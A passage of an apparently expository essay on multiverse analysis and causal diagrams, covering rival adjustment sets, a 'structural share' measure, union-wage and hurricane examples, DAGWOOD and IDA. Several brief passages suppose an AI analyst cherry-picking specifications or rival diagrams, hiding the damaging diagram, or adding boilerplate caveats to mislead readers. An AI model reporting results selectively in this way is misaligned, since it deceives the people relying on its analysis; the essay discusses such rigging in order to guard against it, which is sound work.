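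They suggest sorting each decision into one of three kinds before running anything:

| Kind of decision | What the analyst knows | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | The options estimate the same effect about equally well | Two common cut-offs for extreme values | Put both in one multiverse |
| Non-equivalent | One option is better, or the options estimate different effects | Including or leaving out a known confounder | Use the better option, and analyse different effects separately |
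| Uncertain | The options may well differ, but nobody knows which is better | A control that might be a mediator or a collider | Explore the options separately |

Analysts can easily mistake an uncertain decision for a choice between equivalent options, because in both cases they have no reason to prefer one option. But an uncertain decision can change the answer completely, whereas choosing between equivalent options shouldn't change it much.

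Del Giudice and Gangestad illustrate the difference with simulated data for 300 people, in which inflammation makes depression worse. They set the direct effect, the part that doesn't run through pain, at 0.20. Age is a confounder, and fatigue, which inflammation and depression both cause, is a collider. Four blood markers measure inflammation imperfectly, and one of them is nearly useless.

They first analysed these data as a careless researcher might, by trying every combination of analysis choices. There were 19 ways to use the blood markers, 16 combinations of four possible controls (age, pain, fatigue and a genetic measure) and four ways to treat extreme values, which makes 19 × 16 × 4 = 1,216 specifications. The estimates ran from −0.16 to 0.25, with a median of 0.01, and 27% were statistically significant. Most people would conclude that the result is fragile and that there is probably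 no effect.

The median is near zero largely because of fatigue. Fatigue is a collider, and adjusting for it biases the estimate toward making inflammation look protective, which cancels out the real harm in the estimate or even reverses its sign. Half the specifications include fatigue because a grid of all combinations includes each control in half of them. Only two of the 16 sets of controls adjust for age and pain and leave fatigue out, as an analyst estimating the direct effect should.

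Del Giudice and Gangestad then supposed that the researcher knew the role of every variable except fatigue, which might be a collider or a mediator, with inflammation making people tired and tiredness making them depressed. They ran six specifications for each possibility, using the two best combinations of blood markers and three rules for extreme values. The estimates were all significant and fell between 0.14 and 0.16 when fatigue was treated as a collider, but none were significant when it was treated as a mediator, and they fell between −0.04 and 0.01.

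So the evidence that looked fragile across 1,216 specifications is quite stable once the analyst chooses a diagram. Nearly all the disagreement that matters comes from the direction of the arrow between fatigue and depression. The data can't be used to tell which direction is right, because the two diagrams are Markov equivalent.

Simonsohn and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that an effect estimated with a control often means something different from the effect estimated without it, and that their method should reduce the influence of arbitrary choices but not of theory. Still, they varied the controls in their own hurricane example. This may not have mattered much there, since weather services name storms before any deaths occur, but researchers who copy the example with survey data can easily go wrong.

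### Twenty-nine teams and a vague question

A vague question can produce a spread of answers that looks like disagreement about methods. In a well-known experiment, 29 teams of researchers used the same football data to test whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The median odds ratio was 1.31, meaning that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest-skinned. But the estimates ranged from 0.9, slightly lower odds, to 2.9, almost three times the odds. Many people took this range as a sign that social scientists can't give reliable answers.

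Auspurg and Brüderl, who later disputed the finding about ideological bias, examined the teams' reports and found that the teams had not all answered the same question. Some asked whether darker-skinned players get more red cards, for whatever reason, which requires no controls. Most asked whether referees discriminate, which requires comparing players who are similar in things like position and minutes played. Others tried to predict red cards as accurately as possible, and a few experimented with unusual methods because they knew other teams would cover the usual ones.

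Someone predicting red cards can use any variable that helps, which may include the number of goals a player scores. But in a study of discrimination, goals are a bad control because red cards reduce them. A player who gets a red card has to leave the pitch and misses the next match.

Auspurg and Brüderl chose the question about discrimination and ran hundreds of specifications that they considered suitable for it. The estimates still varied, but over a much smaller range than the teams' answers. Rohrer and colleagues cite this as evidence that restricting an analysis to one estimand can greatly reduce the spread.

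Even so, adjusting for position is safe only under some diagrams. Suppose coaches tend to put both darker-skinned players and aggressive players in defence. Position is then a collider between skin tone and aggressiveness. Lighter-skinned defenders would be more aggressive on average than darker-skinned ones, so adjusting for position could hide discrimination by referees. A precise question removes one source of disagreement, but the analyst still needs a diagram to answer it.

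### A few thoughtful models or billions of regressions

Rohrer and colleagues think that which specifications belong in a multiverse depends largely on its purpose. If the aim is to criticise a study, it can be reasonable to include specifications with different estimands, as long as the researchers might plausibly have tried them. The multiverse then shows how much freedom the researchers had. This is useful when an AI is suspected of cherry-picking, because it shows what else the AI could have reported. Mixing estimands becomes a problem when people use the multiverse to find the right answer.

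The share of specifications that give a positive estimate depends on how many options the analyst listed for each decision, and many specifications are near-copies of one another. A 90% share therefore does not mean that the effect is 90% likely to be positive, though it is often read that way. Rohrer and colleagues discuss instead treating every result in the multiverse as possible, and none as more likely because it occurs more often. This is safer, but every specification must be justified, since one bad specification would add a false possibility.

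Another way to deal with bad specifications is to give them less weight. The sociologist Adam Slez objected that Young and Holsteen's method counts every model equally, however badly it fits the data, and so exaggerates the uncertainty. Standard model-averaging methods give more weight to better-fitting models. Young replied that a good fit is desirable for prediction but does not show that a model estimates a causal effect correctly.

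Del Giudice and Gangestad's simulated data support Young on this point. Fatigue has a correlation of 0.65 with depression, so it alone accounts for 42% (0.65²) of the variation in depression. Pain, the next best predictor, accounts for 17%. Weighting by fit would strongly favour the specifications that include fatigue, which wrongly make the effect of inflammation disappear. But Slez was right that equal weights are also a choice, and they gave us a median estimate of 0.01 for an effect of 0.20.

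Researchers had the same argument on a larger scale in 2025, when Ganslmeier and Vlandas published a set of multiverse analyses in political science and concluded that results vary greatly with the choice of model. Auspurg replied that a few thoughtful models are a better test of robustness than billions of regressions. According to Rohrer and colleagues, she found in her reanalysis that many of the models were no longer justified once she had chosen a clear estimand, and that these models had produced much of the variation.

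Auspurg's advice seems right where the analyst knows which controls are confounders and which are consequences of the treatment. People who run every combination of controls are often trying to avoid that question. Someone who picks a few models has to answer it, but can choose whichever answer suits their conclusion. In the debate over trade unions and pay, for example, the data on occupation don't show whether people's jobs led them to join a union or joining a union led them to their jobs.

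## How are results reported under several rival diagrams?

An analyst who can't tell whether people's jobs lead them into unions or the reverse can estimate the effect of unions on pay under each assumption and report each estimate with its assumption. Del Giudice and Gangestad did this by hand when they ran one set of specifications with fatigue as a collider and another with fatigue as a mediator.

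In *Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification*, Wysocki, Lawson and Rhemtulla (2022) described the same idea in general terms. As Okubo recounts, they advise researchers to write down the plausible causal structures and work out the right controls for each. If the controls differ, researchers should present the estimates as competing answers. If some structure has no right set of controls, they should say so.

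Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, recommend separate multiverses when different sets of controls estimate different effects. For example, someone might want to know both the total effect of exercise on mood and the part that doesn't run through sleep, and both answers can be correct. Rival diagrams are a slightly different situation because they give competing answers to one question, so at most one answer is right unless they happen to coincide.

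Okubo turned these suggestions into a procedure and wrote software that carries out most of it. His paper is a single-author preprint from September 2026, so other researchers have had little time to test the procedure, but it relies on established rules for choosing controls.

### From a disagreement to a list of analyses

The analyst first defines the estimand by stating which treatment they are comparing with what, on which outcome scale and in which population. They also have to say whether they want the total effect or a direct one, because the two may require different controls.

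Next the analyst draws the candidate diagrams by starting with the arrows everyone accepts, listing the plausible roles of each disputed control, and combining them. Two disputed controls with two possible roles each give four diagrams, minus any combination that makes no sense. Okubo wants a reason for every disputed arrow, either a published mechanism or an argument the analyst labels as hypothetical. He also asks analysts to include the defensible diagram that is worst for their conclusion.

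The analyst then finds each diagram's valid adjustment sets. Okubo uses a more permissive version of the back-door rule. It excludes only the variables on a route from the supposed cause to the outcome, the outcome itself, and anything these affect, rather than everything the cause affects. For example, if exercise leads people to buy running shoes but the shoes don't affect their mood, the analyst may adjust for shoes when estimating the effect of exercise on mood, though there is no reason to.

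Under a given diagram, a control is *required* if every valid set includes it, *forbidden* if none does and *optional* if only some do. Okubo illustrates this with two abstract controls, which we can make concrete with an imaginary study of tutoring and exam marks. Everyone agrees that parents' income affects both who gets a tutor and how well students do, so income is a confounder, but people disagree about homework. Tutors may get students to do more of it, it may affect marks but be unrelated to tutoring, or students who do a lot of it may be the ones who sign up for a tutor.

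| Assumed role of homework | Income | Homework | Valid adjustment sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Required | Forbidden | Income |
| Affects marks only | Required | Optional | Income; income and homework |
| Confounder | Required | Required | Income and homework |

An ordinary multiverse analysis would also include specifications with no controls and with homework as the only control. None of the rival diagrams justifies these, because they leave out income. If the remaining estimates differ, the reader knows the difference comes from how the diagrams link homework and tutoring.

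Two diagrams can give every control the same label but allow different specifications. Suppose income affects homework and marks, and homework affects who gets a tutor but not marks. The back-door path then runs from tutoring through homework and income to marks, and adjusting for either homework or income closes it. Each control is therefore optional on its own, but the analyst can't leave out both. If neither control affected who gets a tutor, each would still be optional, and the analyst could leave out both. Okubo's software therefore checks every combination of controls under every diagram.

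Finally, the analyst reports the results of the licensed specifications separately for each diagram, along with how many specifications the diagram licenses and how many of these it shares with other diagrams. A diagram with no valid adjustment set stays in the report, marked as giving no estimate, because dropping it would make the data look more informative than they are.

Drawing and defending the diagrams is the hard part, and the computing is quick. The software fits each specification once and then sorts the results by diagram, so adding a diagram takes almost no extra computing time. Okubo's largest run, with 1,296 specifications and three diagrams, took seconds on a laptop.

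### How much of the spread comes from the diagrams?

After sorting the results, the analyst can divide the spread of the licensed estimates into two parts. W is the spread within diagrams, which comes from choices such as how to treat extreme values. B is the spread between diagrams. Give each diagram g a weight w_g, and let μ_g and v_g be the average and variance of its licensed estimates. Then

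W = Σ w_g v_g

B = Σ w_g (μ_g − μ̄)²

structural share = B / (B + W)

where μ̄ is the weighted average of the μ_g. Okubo's default is to weight the diagrams equally.

Suppose the tutoring study has two rival diagrams, with homework as a mediator in one and a confounder in the other. Each licenses two specifications, which differ only in how they treat extreme marks. The mediator diagram gives effects of 5.2 and 4.8 marks, and the confounder diagram gives 2.1 and 1.9. The averages are 5 and 2, so

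W = (0.04 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.025

B = (1.5² + 1.5²) / 2 = 2.25

structural share = 2.25 / 2.275 = 99%

Now suppose the treatment of extreme marks matters much more, so that the mediator diagram gives 7 and 3 and the confounder diagram gives 4 and 0. The averages are still 5 and 2, so B is still 2.25, but W rises to 4 and the structural share falls to 36%. Changing the role of homework still shifts the average estimate by three marks, but the estimate now also varies by four marks within each diagram, depending on how extreme marks are treated.

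Okubo suggests looking for one of three patterns:

- If the share is high and the gap between diagrams is too large to be sampling error, there is a real causal dispute. The analyst needs evidence about the disputed arrows, and more specifications won't help.
- If the share is low and the estimates within each diagram are close together, the finding is robust under every diagram considered.
- If the share is low and the estimates within each diagram are far apart, the finding is fragile whichever diagram is right.

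The structural share is easy to misread on its own. Okubo simulated 200 datasets in which the disputed controls had no effect on the outcome, so all four of his diagrams led to the same correct answer. The median structural share was still 49%, and it was above 93% in one dataset in twenty. The diagrams' averages differed only by chance, typically by 0.017 when the true effect was 0.2, but the spread within each diagram was also so small that these differences could produce a large share.

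The share also depends on which specifications the analyst lists. In one of Okubo's examples, one diagram gives estimates of −1 and 1 and another gives 0 and 2. W is 1, B is 0.25 and the share is 20%. The analyst then adds a variant of the method that always returns the diagram's average, so the estimates become −1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 2, 1, 1. W halves and the share rises to 33%, although the gap between the diagrams' averages has not changed. A diagram that allows only one specification has no spread, which also tends to raise the share.

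Readers should therefore look first at the gap between diagrams, in the units of the outcome, and at how precisely the data determine it. Okubo measures this precision with a bootstrap. He draws a sample of the same size from the people in the data, allowing repeats, then reruns every specification and records the gap. He does this 500 times. He uses the same people for every diagram in each round, so much of the sampling error cancels when he subtracts one diagram's average from another's.

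### A robust result with four different answers

In another simulation, Okubo set the true effect at 0.50 and showed that an ordinary multiverse analysis could pass every robustness test without revealing a large disagreement about the size of the effect. He created 300 datasets of 2,000 people each, with five possible controls: a confounder, a mediator, a collider, a variable that affects only the outcome and a variable that affects only the treatment. The imaginary analyst thinks the mediator and the collider might each be a confounder, so there are four possible diagrams.

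Pooling all 32 combinations of controls gave an impressive result. Every estimate was positive, 98.7% were statistically significant and the robustness ratio was 2.04, just above the conventional threshold of 2. But the average estimates under the four diagrams differed by a factor of five:

| The analyst treats the collider as | The analyst treats the mediator as | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
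| A collider (correct) | A mediator (correct) | 0.501 |
| A confounder | A mediator (correct) | 0.393 |
| A collider (correct) | A confounder | 0.201 |
| A confounder | A confounder | 0.092 |

The true effect is 0.5, of which 0.2 is direct and 0.3 runs through the mediator. Adjusting for the mediator lowers the estimate by 0.3, and adjusting for the collider lowers it by roughly another 0.1.

Estimates barely varied within each diagram, with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.03, so the three wrong answers looked as reliable as the right one. The structural share, meaning the share of variation due to the choice of diagram, was 97.5%. When the results are reported separately for each diagram, readers can see that the effect could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.50 depending on two disputed arrows, though they can't tell that 0.50 is correct.

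The pooled analysis got the direction right, and all four diagrams agree on it. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the treatment helps, but someone deciding whether it is worth the money needs the size of the effect. Okubo also acknowledges that he gave the disputed arrows large effects, which partly guarantees a high share. When he halved all the effects in a larger version of the simulation, the gap between the highest and lowest diagrams shrank from 0.41 to about 0.10.

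He also let a standard algorithm choose the controls. Because a mediator predicts the outcome well, the algorithm kept it in all 300 datasets and underestimated the effect by 0.42 on average. This is not a fair test of the algorithm, since its designers assume that someone has already removed the ineligible controls, but the diagrams disagree about which controls are ineligible.

### Do unions raise pay?

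Okubo's most informative real example is the dispute over whether to adjust for occupation when estimating the effect of unions on pay. He used two American surveys. One covers 595 heads of household who worked in the private sector every year from 1976 to 1982 and records whether a union contract set their wages in 1982.

He first ran 768 specifications, which included every combination of the available controls. The average estimate was 0.076 log points, or about 8% higher pay for workers with a union contract. But this result is fragile by the usual standards, because 22% of the estimates had the opposite sign, a quarter were not significant and the robustness ratio was only 1.05.

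Most of the uncertainty came from the choice of specification. A ratio of 1.05 implies a total standard error of 0.076 / 1.05, or about 0.072. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.065 across specifications, which leaves about 0.03 for ordinary sampling error.

All the diagrams from which Okubo obtained an estimate require adjustment for education, work experience, gender, ethnicity, region and whether the person lives in a metropolitan area. They differ on whether to adjust for occupation and industry, and for marriage, which could be partly a result of having a secure, well-paid job. Together, the diagrams allow only 16 of the 768 specifications, and all 16 estimates are positive and significant.

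| Assumed to come before union coverage | Assumed to follow from it | Licensed specifications | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, industry | None | 4 | 0.103 |
| Occupation, industry | Marriage | 2 | 0.105 |
| None | Occupation, industry | 4 | 0.071 |
| None | Occupation, industry, marriage | 2 | 0.073 |
| Occupation | Industry | 4 | 0.106 |
| Industry | Occupation | 4 | 0.066 |
| Earlier occupation | Later occupation | 0 | No estimate |

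(The specifications in the table add up to 20 because two diagrams license each of four specifications.)

The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption about occupation. It is about 0.10 (roughly 11% higher pay) if people's occupations came before union coverage and about 0.07 (roughly 7%) if they resulted from it. Assumptions about industry and marriage barely change these figures.

Adjusting for occupation raises the estimate because union contracts covered 55% of the blue-collar workers but only 18% of the white-collar workers, and blue-collar jobs paid less. The analyst should adjust if people were already in blue-collar work, because their lower pay then isn't an effect of the union. If union coverage led them into blue-collar work, the lower pay is part of the union's effect, and adjusting would wrongly remove it.

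Estimates from the diagrams that put both occupation and industry first differ by 0.032 from those that put union coverage first. The difference was between 0.011 and 0.054 in 95% of the bootstrap samples, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A reader who looked only at the separate estimates might have missed this, because their bootstrap ranges overlap a great deal (0.052 to 0.158 for the first diagram in the table and 0.024 to 0.121 for the third). The difference is more precise than either estimate because an unusual sample tends to move both estimates in the same direction.

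The diagram in the last row may well be the most realistic. A person's occupation affects whether they get a union job, and having a union job affects which occupation they move to. Okubo analysed only the 1982 survey, which records only the later occupation. Adjusting for it removes part of the union's effect, but not adjusting for it leaves the back-door path through the earlier occupation open. No set of controls solves both problems, so he can't estimate the effect under this diagram. Data on people's occupations before they got union jobs might solve both, provided that nothing else unmeasured affects both union coverage and pay.

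Okubo describes the case as one in which a verdict of fragility was reversed, but comparing rival diagrams was only partly responsible. The negative estimates came from specifications that adjusted for people's jobs but not their schooling, and any one of the six diagrams that give estimates would have ruled out those specifications. Comparing several diagrams also showed the difference between 7% and 11%, and that under one plausible diagram the data give no answer.

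The six diagrams also share the assumption that no other unmeasured difference between workers matters. Cornwell and Rupert (1988) followed the same workers over seven years, which let them remove fixed differences between people. They estimated an effect of only 0.014, which was not significant. Okubo points out that the two results aren't directly comparable, because the earlier analysis also adjusted for changes in occupation and industry and so may have removed part of the union's effect. Even so, I would not treat 7% to 11% as settled, and Okubo himself calls the disputed arrows hypotheses rather than established mechanisms.

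The pooled analysis erred in the opposite way on the other survey, of 534 workers in May 1985. All 768 specifications gave positive and significant estimates, with an average of 0.246 and a robustness ratio of 4.1, so the pooled result looked very robust. But 95.8% of those specifications are not licensed by any of the six diagrams, and most of these leave out schooling or experience. The average estimates under the six diagrams range from 0.196 to 0.215. The pooled analysis was right that workers in union jobs earn more, but its average was too high under every diagram.

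This survey also shows that a high structural share does not necessarily mean a serious causal dispute. The share was 84%, but the gap between putting people's jobs first and putting the union first was only 0.011, with a bootstrap range of −0.026 to 0.050. The range for the share itself was 11% to 99%.

### When the diagrams agree

Okubo also returned to the claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, and found it fragile under every diagram. One dispute is whether the year is a confounder, since all Atlantic storms had female names before 1979 and deaths were falling over the period. The other is whether to adjust for property damage. If people prepare less for a storm with a feminine name, the name causes some of the damage, and analysts shouldn't adjust for it.

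These disputes give four diagrams. Okubo ran all 16 combinations of four controls on 92 storms, and under each diagram at most a quarter of the estimates it allowed were significant. The structural share was 15.5%. People who believe the claim therefore can't defend it by saying that critics used the wrong controls.

A valid adjustment set doesn't guarantee a sensible model, so an analyst still has to check that each specification a diagram allows fits the data reasonably well. In a larger set of specifications, when Okubo's main type of regression adjusted for damage and used all the storms, it predicted between 3.9 and 41 times as many deaths as occurred. He concluded that the small differences between diagrams that give damage different roles came from these badly fitting models.

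Okubo drew his own diagrams, while Dee, Kimmel and colleagues, in *Practical guidance for more open, transparent and robust causal claims in ecology*, asked two experts from their own team to draw one each. The team used an experiment in a New Mexico grassland, where shelters cut growing-season rainfall by 66% for more than seven years, to find out how much drought reduces plant growth and how much of that reduction happens because the soil is drier.

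The experts produced different diagrams even though Dee and colleagues had told them to focus on soil moisture. One diagram called for adjusting for the soil and vegetation before the experiment, and the other for rainfall, temperature and initial plant cover. Yet the results were nearly the same:

| | First expert's diagram | Second expert's diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect of drought on plant growth | −87.60 | −88.40 |
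| Part of the effect that runs through soil moisture | −1.68 (−11.32 to 8.44) | 0.78 (−4.17 to 5.84) |

The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals. The preprint is unfinished in places. It describes the total effect as about 2% more negative under the first diagram than under the second, but in these figures it is slightly less negative. The preprint also has a placeholder where a supporting number should be.

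We should expect both diagrams to give the same total effect, because the researchers assigned the shelters at random, which leaves no back-door paths. The diagrams mattered only for the part of the effect that runs through soil moisture, which the researchers did not randomize. Agreement on that part is weak evidence, because both diagrams contain confounders, such as soil texture, that the team did not measure. Under Okubo's rule for missing adjustment sets, neither diagram would give an estimate for that part.

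A doctoral thesis, *Causal effect sensitivity across a multiverse of structural equation models*, develops a formal test of whether rival diagrams agree. A structural equation model is a set of jointly fitted equations that describe how each variable depends on its causes. The test checks whether estimates of one effect from several competing models of the same data differ by more than chance would explain. If they don't, the thesis suggests researchers could ignore the differences between the models.

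That seems reasonable when the data are precise enough to detect a difference that matters. In the survey of 534 workers, for example, the gap between the results under the two assumptions about jobs was not distinguishable from zero, but it could have been as large as 0.05, which is more than the gap in the other survey, so a non-significant test would not show that the role of occupation is unimportant. With hundreds of thousands of people, even a trivial gap could be statistically significant. Readers learn more from an estimate of the gap and its uncertainty than from whether the gap passed a test.

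### Show every answer, average them or give a range?

A candidate set may contain half a dozen diagrams, and a reader will want something shorter than six sets of results. The analyst could show every answer, average them or give the range. We can compare these options using two cases: the example of exercise, energy and mood, and the survey of 595 workers.

| | Exercise and mood | Union coverage and pay |
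|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 0.30 if energy is a mediator, −0.28 if it is a confounder | About 0.10 if occupation comes first, about 0.07 if it follows, no estimate if both happen |
| Average | 0.01 | 0.087 |
| Range | −0.28 to 0.30 | 0.066 to 0.106 |

Averaging the estimates is the most convenient option but loses the most information. As in a multiverse analysis, the average of 0.01 for exercise matches neither diagram's estimate, and it also depends on how many diagrams the analyst draws on each side. If someone splits the confounder diagram into three versions that give the same estimate, the average falls to about −0.14 without any new evidence about exercise.

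An average makes more sense if there are good reasons from outside the dataset to think one diagram is more probable. Suppose a worker thinks there is a 70% chance that occupation comes before union coverage and a 30% chance that it comes after. Their best single guess, using the first and third diagrams in the table of union results, would be 0.7 × 0.103 + 0.3 × 0.071, or about 0.093. But these weights can't be estimated from the data when the diagrams are Markov equivalent, and two people who disagree about the arrows will also disagree about the weights. Okubo therefore makes separate results the default and treats a pooled number as optional.

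A range does not change when the analyst adds more copies of the same diagram, and it needs no weights. It is also useful for checking a claim about direction. Across all six union diagrams, the bootstrap ranges run from a low of 0.019 to a high of 0.160, so the effect is positive throughout. But a single far-fetched diagram can widen a range, and a range leaves out any diagram that gives no estimate. For example, "0.066 to 0.106" doesn't show that the effect can't be estimated from the survey under one plausible diagram.

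Readers also can't tell from a range alone which assumption produces each end. A reader who knows that workers in some industry choose their occupations long before they meet a union could use that to pick 0.10 over 0.07, but only if the report states which assumption produced each number.

For readers who don't know the field, I think it's best to show every answer but group the diagrams that give nearly the same one. In the union case, a report could say in one sentence that a union contract raised pay by about 11% if people's occupations came before union coverage and by about 7% if their occupations resulted from it, and that the effect can't be estimated from the survey if both happened. Readers would then know that they need to find out which of these happened.

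## Who picks the rival diagrams, and can the set be rigged?

Reporting a separate answer for each diagram helps readers only if the candidate set (the diagrams in the report) is fair, and the number of possible diagrams is enormous. Three variables allow 25. Each of the three pairs can have no arrow or an arrow in either direction, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, and two are excluded because they form loops. *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes*, an entry in the online encyclopedia of number sequences OEIS, gives 29,281 for five variables and about 4.2 quintillion for ten. At a million diagrams a second, a computer would need more than 130,000 years to draw all the ten-variable ones.

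Most possible diagrams are not worth reporting. In some, for example, a student's exam mark changes their parents' income. Somebody therefore has to pick a few, and an AI that picks them itself can cherry-pick the set in much the same way as it could cherry-pick a single diagram.

### Generating rivals by rule

One way to limit an analyst's freedom to choose the rivals is to generate them with a fixed rule. Haber, Wood and colleagues (2020) proposed one in *DAG With Omitted Objects Displayed (DAGWOOD)*. It starts from the diagram an analysis implies and makes small changes to it. A changed diagram counts as a rival if it has no loops and alters either the adjustment set or the number of causal routes from the supposed cause to the outcome.

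Some changes add to the original diagram. For every pair of variables, the rule adds, in turn, a new arrow in each direction and a hidden common cause. Other changes reverse an existing arrow. If that doesn't produce a valid rival, the rule also reverses arrows next to it until the result is valid.

Their example has one exposure, one outcome and one measured confounder, which we can call exercise, mood and sleep. Sleep affects both exercise and mood, and exercise affects mood. Adding hidden common causes yields only one rival diagram, in which something unrecorded affects both exercise and mood. A hidden common cause of sleep and exercise would make no difference, because adjusting for sleep already blocks the path through it.

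Reversing arrows yields three more rivals. Reversing the arrow between exercise and mood means that mood affects exercise. Reversing the arrow between sleep and exercise makes sleep a mediator. Reversing only the arrow between sleep and mood would create a loop (exercise affects mood, mood affects sleep, sleep affects exercise), so the rule also reverses the arrow between sleep and exercise, which makes sleep a collider.

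The analyst has to supply the fifth alternative in the example, a confounder they know about but didn't adjust for, such as chronic illness.

Suppose we apply this to the exercise survey, where the slope of mood on exercise was 0.30 before adjusting for sleep and zero afterwards. The original diagram, with sleep as a confounder, gives an effect of zero. The alternatives give:

| Alternative diagram | Effect of exercise on mood |
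|---|---|
| Chronic illness affects both, and the survey didn't record it | No estimate |
| Something unknown affects both | No estimate |
| Mood affects exercise | 0 |
| Sleep is a mediator | 0.30 |
| Sleep is a collider | 0.30 |

An AI that used this survey to argue that exercise has no effect on mood would have to show two diagrams under which exercise improves mood and two under which the effect can't be determined from the survey.

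Haber and colleagues want analysts to treat their own model as invalid until they have given a reason to dismiss each alternative. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the analyst, but someone determined to cheat can still get around the rule. The rule makes the smallest possible changes to the original diagram, so a rival that differs in several unrelated ways won't appear unless someone runs the rule again on one of the alternatives. It also lets analysts declare beforehand that certain arrows can't be reversed. This makes sense when the reversed arrow would run backwards in time, but it also makes it easy to exclude an inconvenient rival. Haber and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can't identify the correct diagram.

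### Listing every diagram that fits the data

Another approach uses the data to choose the diagrams. In *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009) studied which genes affect how much vitamin B2 a bacterium produces. They had measurements of gene activity but no experiments and no agreed diagram. Their method, later called IDA, calculates each gene's effect under every diagram that fits the data equally well.

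The method uses the independences in the data to work out which variables are linked and which arrows can point only one way. It then lists all the remaining diagrams, which are Markov equivalent. For each one, it regresses the outcome on the supposed cause, adjusting for every variable with an arrow into the supposed cause. If the outcome has an arrow into the supposed cause, the effect in that diagram is zero.

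For the exercise survey, three diagrams remain:

- In X → Z → Y, exercise has no causes, so there is nothing to adjust for and the effect is 0.30.
- In X ← Z → Y, sleep causes exercise. Adjusting for sleep gives zero.
- In Y → Z → X, sleep again causes exercise, so the effect is again zero.

The result is the list {0.30, 0, 0}. If every number in the list were positive, exercise would improve mood whichever diagram was right. The number closest to zero is a lower bound on the size of the effect. Maathuis and colleagues ranked genes by this bound so that biologists could test the most promising ones in experiments. Here the bound is zero, so the survey doesn't establish that exercise affects mood.

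The list can also reveal rivals that people overlook. In the example with energy instead of sleep, the effect of exercise was 0.30 if energy was a mediator and −0.28 if it was a confounder. All three variables are linked to one another, so six diagrams fit equally well, and the full list of effects is {0.30, 0.30, −0.28, 0, 0, 0}. The three zeros come from diagrams in which mood directly affects exercise. Someone who presented only the mediator and confounder diagrams would have left out the other four, including all three that give zero.

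*A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (2015) points out that one of the listed diagrams is the true one if the sample is large and the method's assumptions hold. One assumption is that no hidden variable affects two of the recorded ones. Another is that independences in the data are not coincidences, such as two effects that cancel out exactly. Without this second assumption, nine of the 25 possible diagrams, instead of three, could produce the exercise survey's correlations, because the six diagrams that link every pair of variables can produce any correlations.

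### Disputes, dates and a stopping rule

DAGWOOD uses no knowledge of the subject unless the analyst supplies it, and IDA uses only the data, so both can produce diagrams that an expert would dismiss. Okubo, whose reporting procedure compares results under each diagram, recommends starting with disputes in the published literature. For example, if researchers have argued for decades about whether to adjust for occupation, each side's position suggests a diagram. He also suggests going through a standard list of good and bad controls, and asking the colleague most likely to reject the finding to draw the diagram under which it fails.

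Dates and institutional rules eliminate many candidate diagrams. For instance, a policy that follows a fixed eligibility rule can't depend on what happens to people afterwards. The relevant date is when something happened, not when researchers recorded it, so the treatment can't affect a person's date of birth even if researchers collect it at the end of the study.

Okubo counts two diagrams as one if they license exactly the same specifications. The set is complete, and the analyst can stop adding to it, when no other defensible diagram would license a different collection of specifications. In the exercise example, the confounder diagram and the diagram in which mood comes first both require adjusting for sleep, so they count as one and the list {0.30, 0, 0} shrinks to {0.30, 0}. Maathuis and colleagues' faster version of IDA gives the same shorter list because it considers only the possible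 causes of exercise, without drawing the rest of each diagram.

Okubo's rule can merge diagrams that a reader would want to keep apart. If mood directly affects exercise, or an unrecorded variable affects both, no adjustment can remove the association between them, so no specification is valid. The two diagrams are therefore interchangeable under the rule, but exercise has no effect on mood in the first and an unknown effect in the second. It would be better to list them separately.

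A larger difficulty is that somebody must decide which diagrams are "defensible" before the analyst can use the rule to tell whether the set is complete.

### Leaving out the damaging diagram

The simplest way to rig a candidate set is to leave out the diagram that would undermine the conclusion. Okubo tested what a reader would notice if the missing diagram were the true one. He simulated 200 datasets of 2,000 people each, with ten possible controls and four rival diagrams. When the set included the true diagram, the average estimate under that diagram was off by 0.001, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect 95.2% of the time. Intervals under the wrong diagrams did so at most 0.4% of the time.

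He then removed the true diagram. The estimates under each of the three remaining diagrams still varied little and were statistically significant, so each diagram looked trustworthy by itself. Nothing in the results showed that all three were wrong.

The structural share (the part of the spread due to differences between diagrams) was 95%, so a reader would still have known that the diagrams disagreed. But Okubo removed only one diagram, and someone trying to mislead could remove more. In his smaller simulation, where the true effect was 0.50, the two diagrams that mistook the mediator for a confounder gave estimates of 0.20 and 0.09. An AI that showed only those two could claim that the effect is modest whichever diagram is right.

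Okubo's main defence is to require that the set include the least favourable defensible diagram, preferably one drawn by a critic. He also suggests registering the set publicly before estimating anything, so that the analyst can't drop a diagram after seeing its result. Registration is weaker protection against an AI, which may be able to run hundreds of analyses privately before registering anything, or infer each diagram's result from published studies of the same data. Having a critic draw a diagram avoids this problem, but the critic may not think of the one that was left out. A second AI model could act as the critic, but would help only if it proposed diagrams the first had left out.

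### Making the same omission in every diagram

A set of diagrams can include all the familiar positions in a dispute and still mislead if every diagram makes the same mistake. In another version of the simulation, Okubo added an unmeasured confounder that appeared in none of the four diagrams, and it shifted the estimates under all four. Under the diagram that was otherwise correct, the estimate was 0.20 too high, and its 95% intervals never contained the true effect.

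The confidence intervals didn't reveal this because they describe how much an estimate might vary from sample to sample, and a hidden confounder biases every sample in the same direction. The structural share didn't reveal it either, since it was 96.5% with the hidden confounder and 97.1% without it. More diagrams of the same kind would have added more estimates with the same bias.

The set can easily be skewed without any intent to deceive. Under Okubo's procedure, analysts fix the parts of the diagram that everyone accepts and vary only the disputed arrows, so an error in the accepted part appears in every rival. For example, all six of his union diagrams that gave an estimate omit unmeasured differences between workers.

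DAGWOOD is a partial remedy because it adds a hidden common cause of the exposure and outcome whenever one would bias the estimate. But that condition holds in nearly every study that relies on adjustment instead of random assignment. Readers who see the same warning on good and bad studies will learn to ignore it, and an AI can add a standard sentence about hidden confounders without weakening its argument. A sensitivity analysis would be more informative, because it shows how strong the hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion.

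### Padding the set

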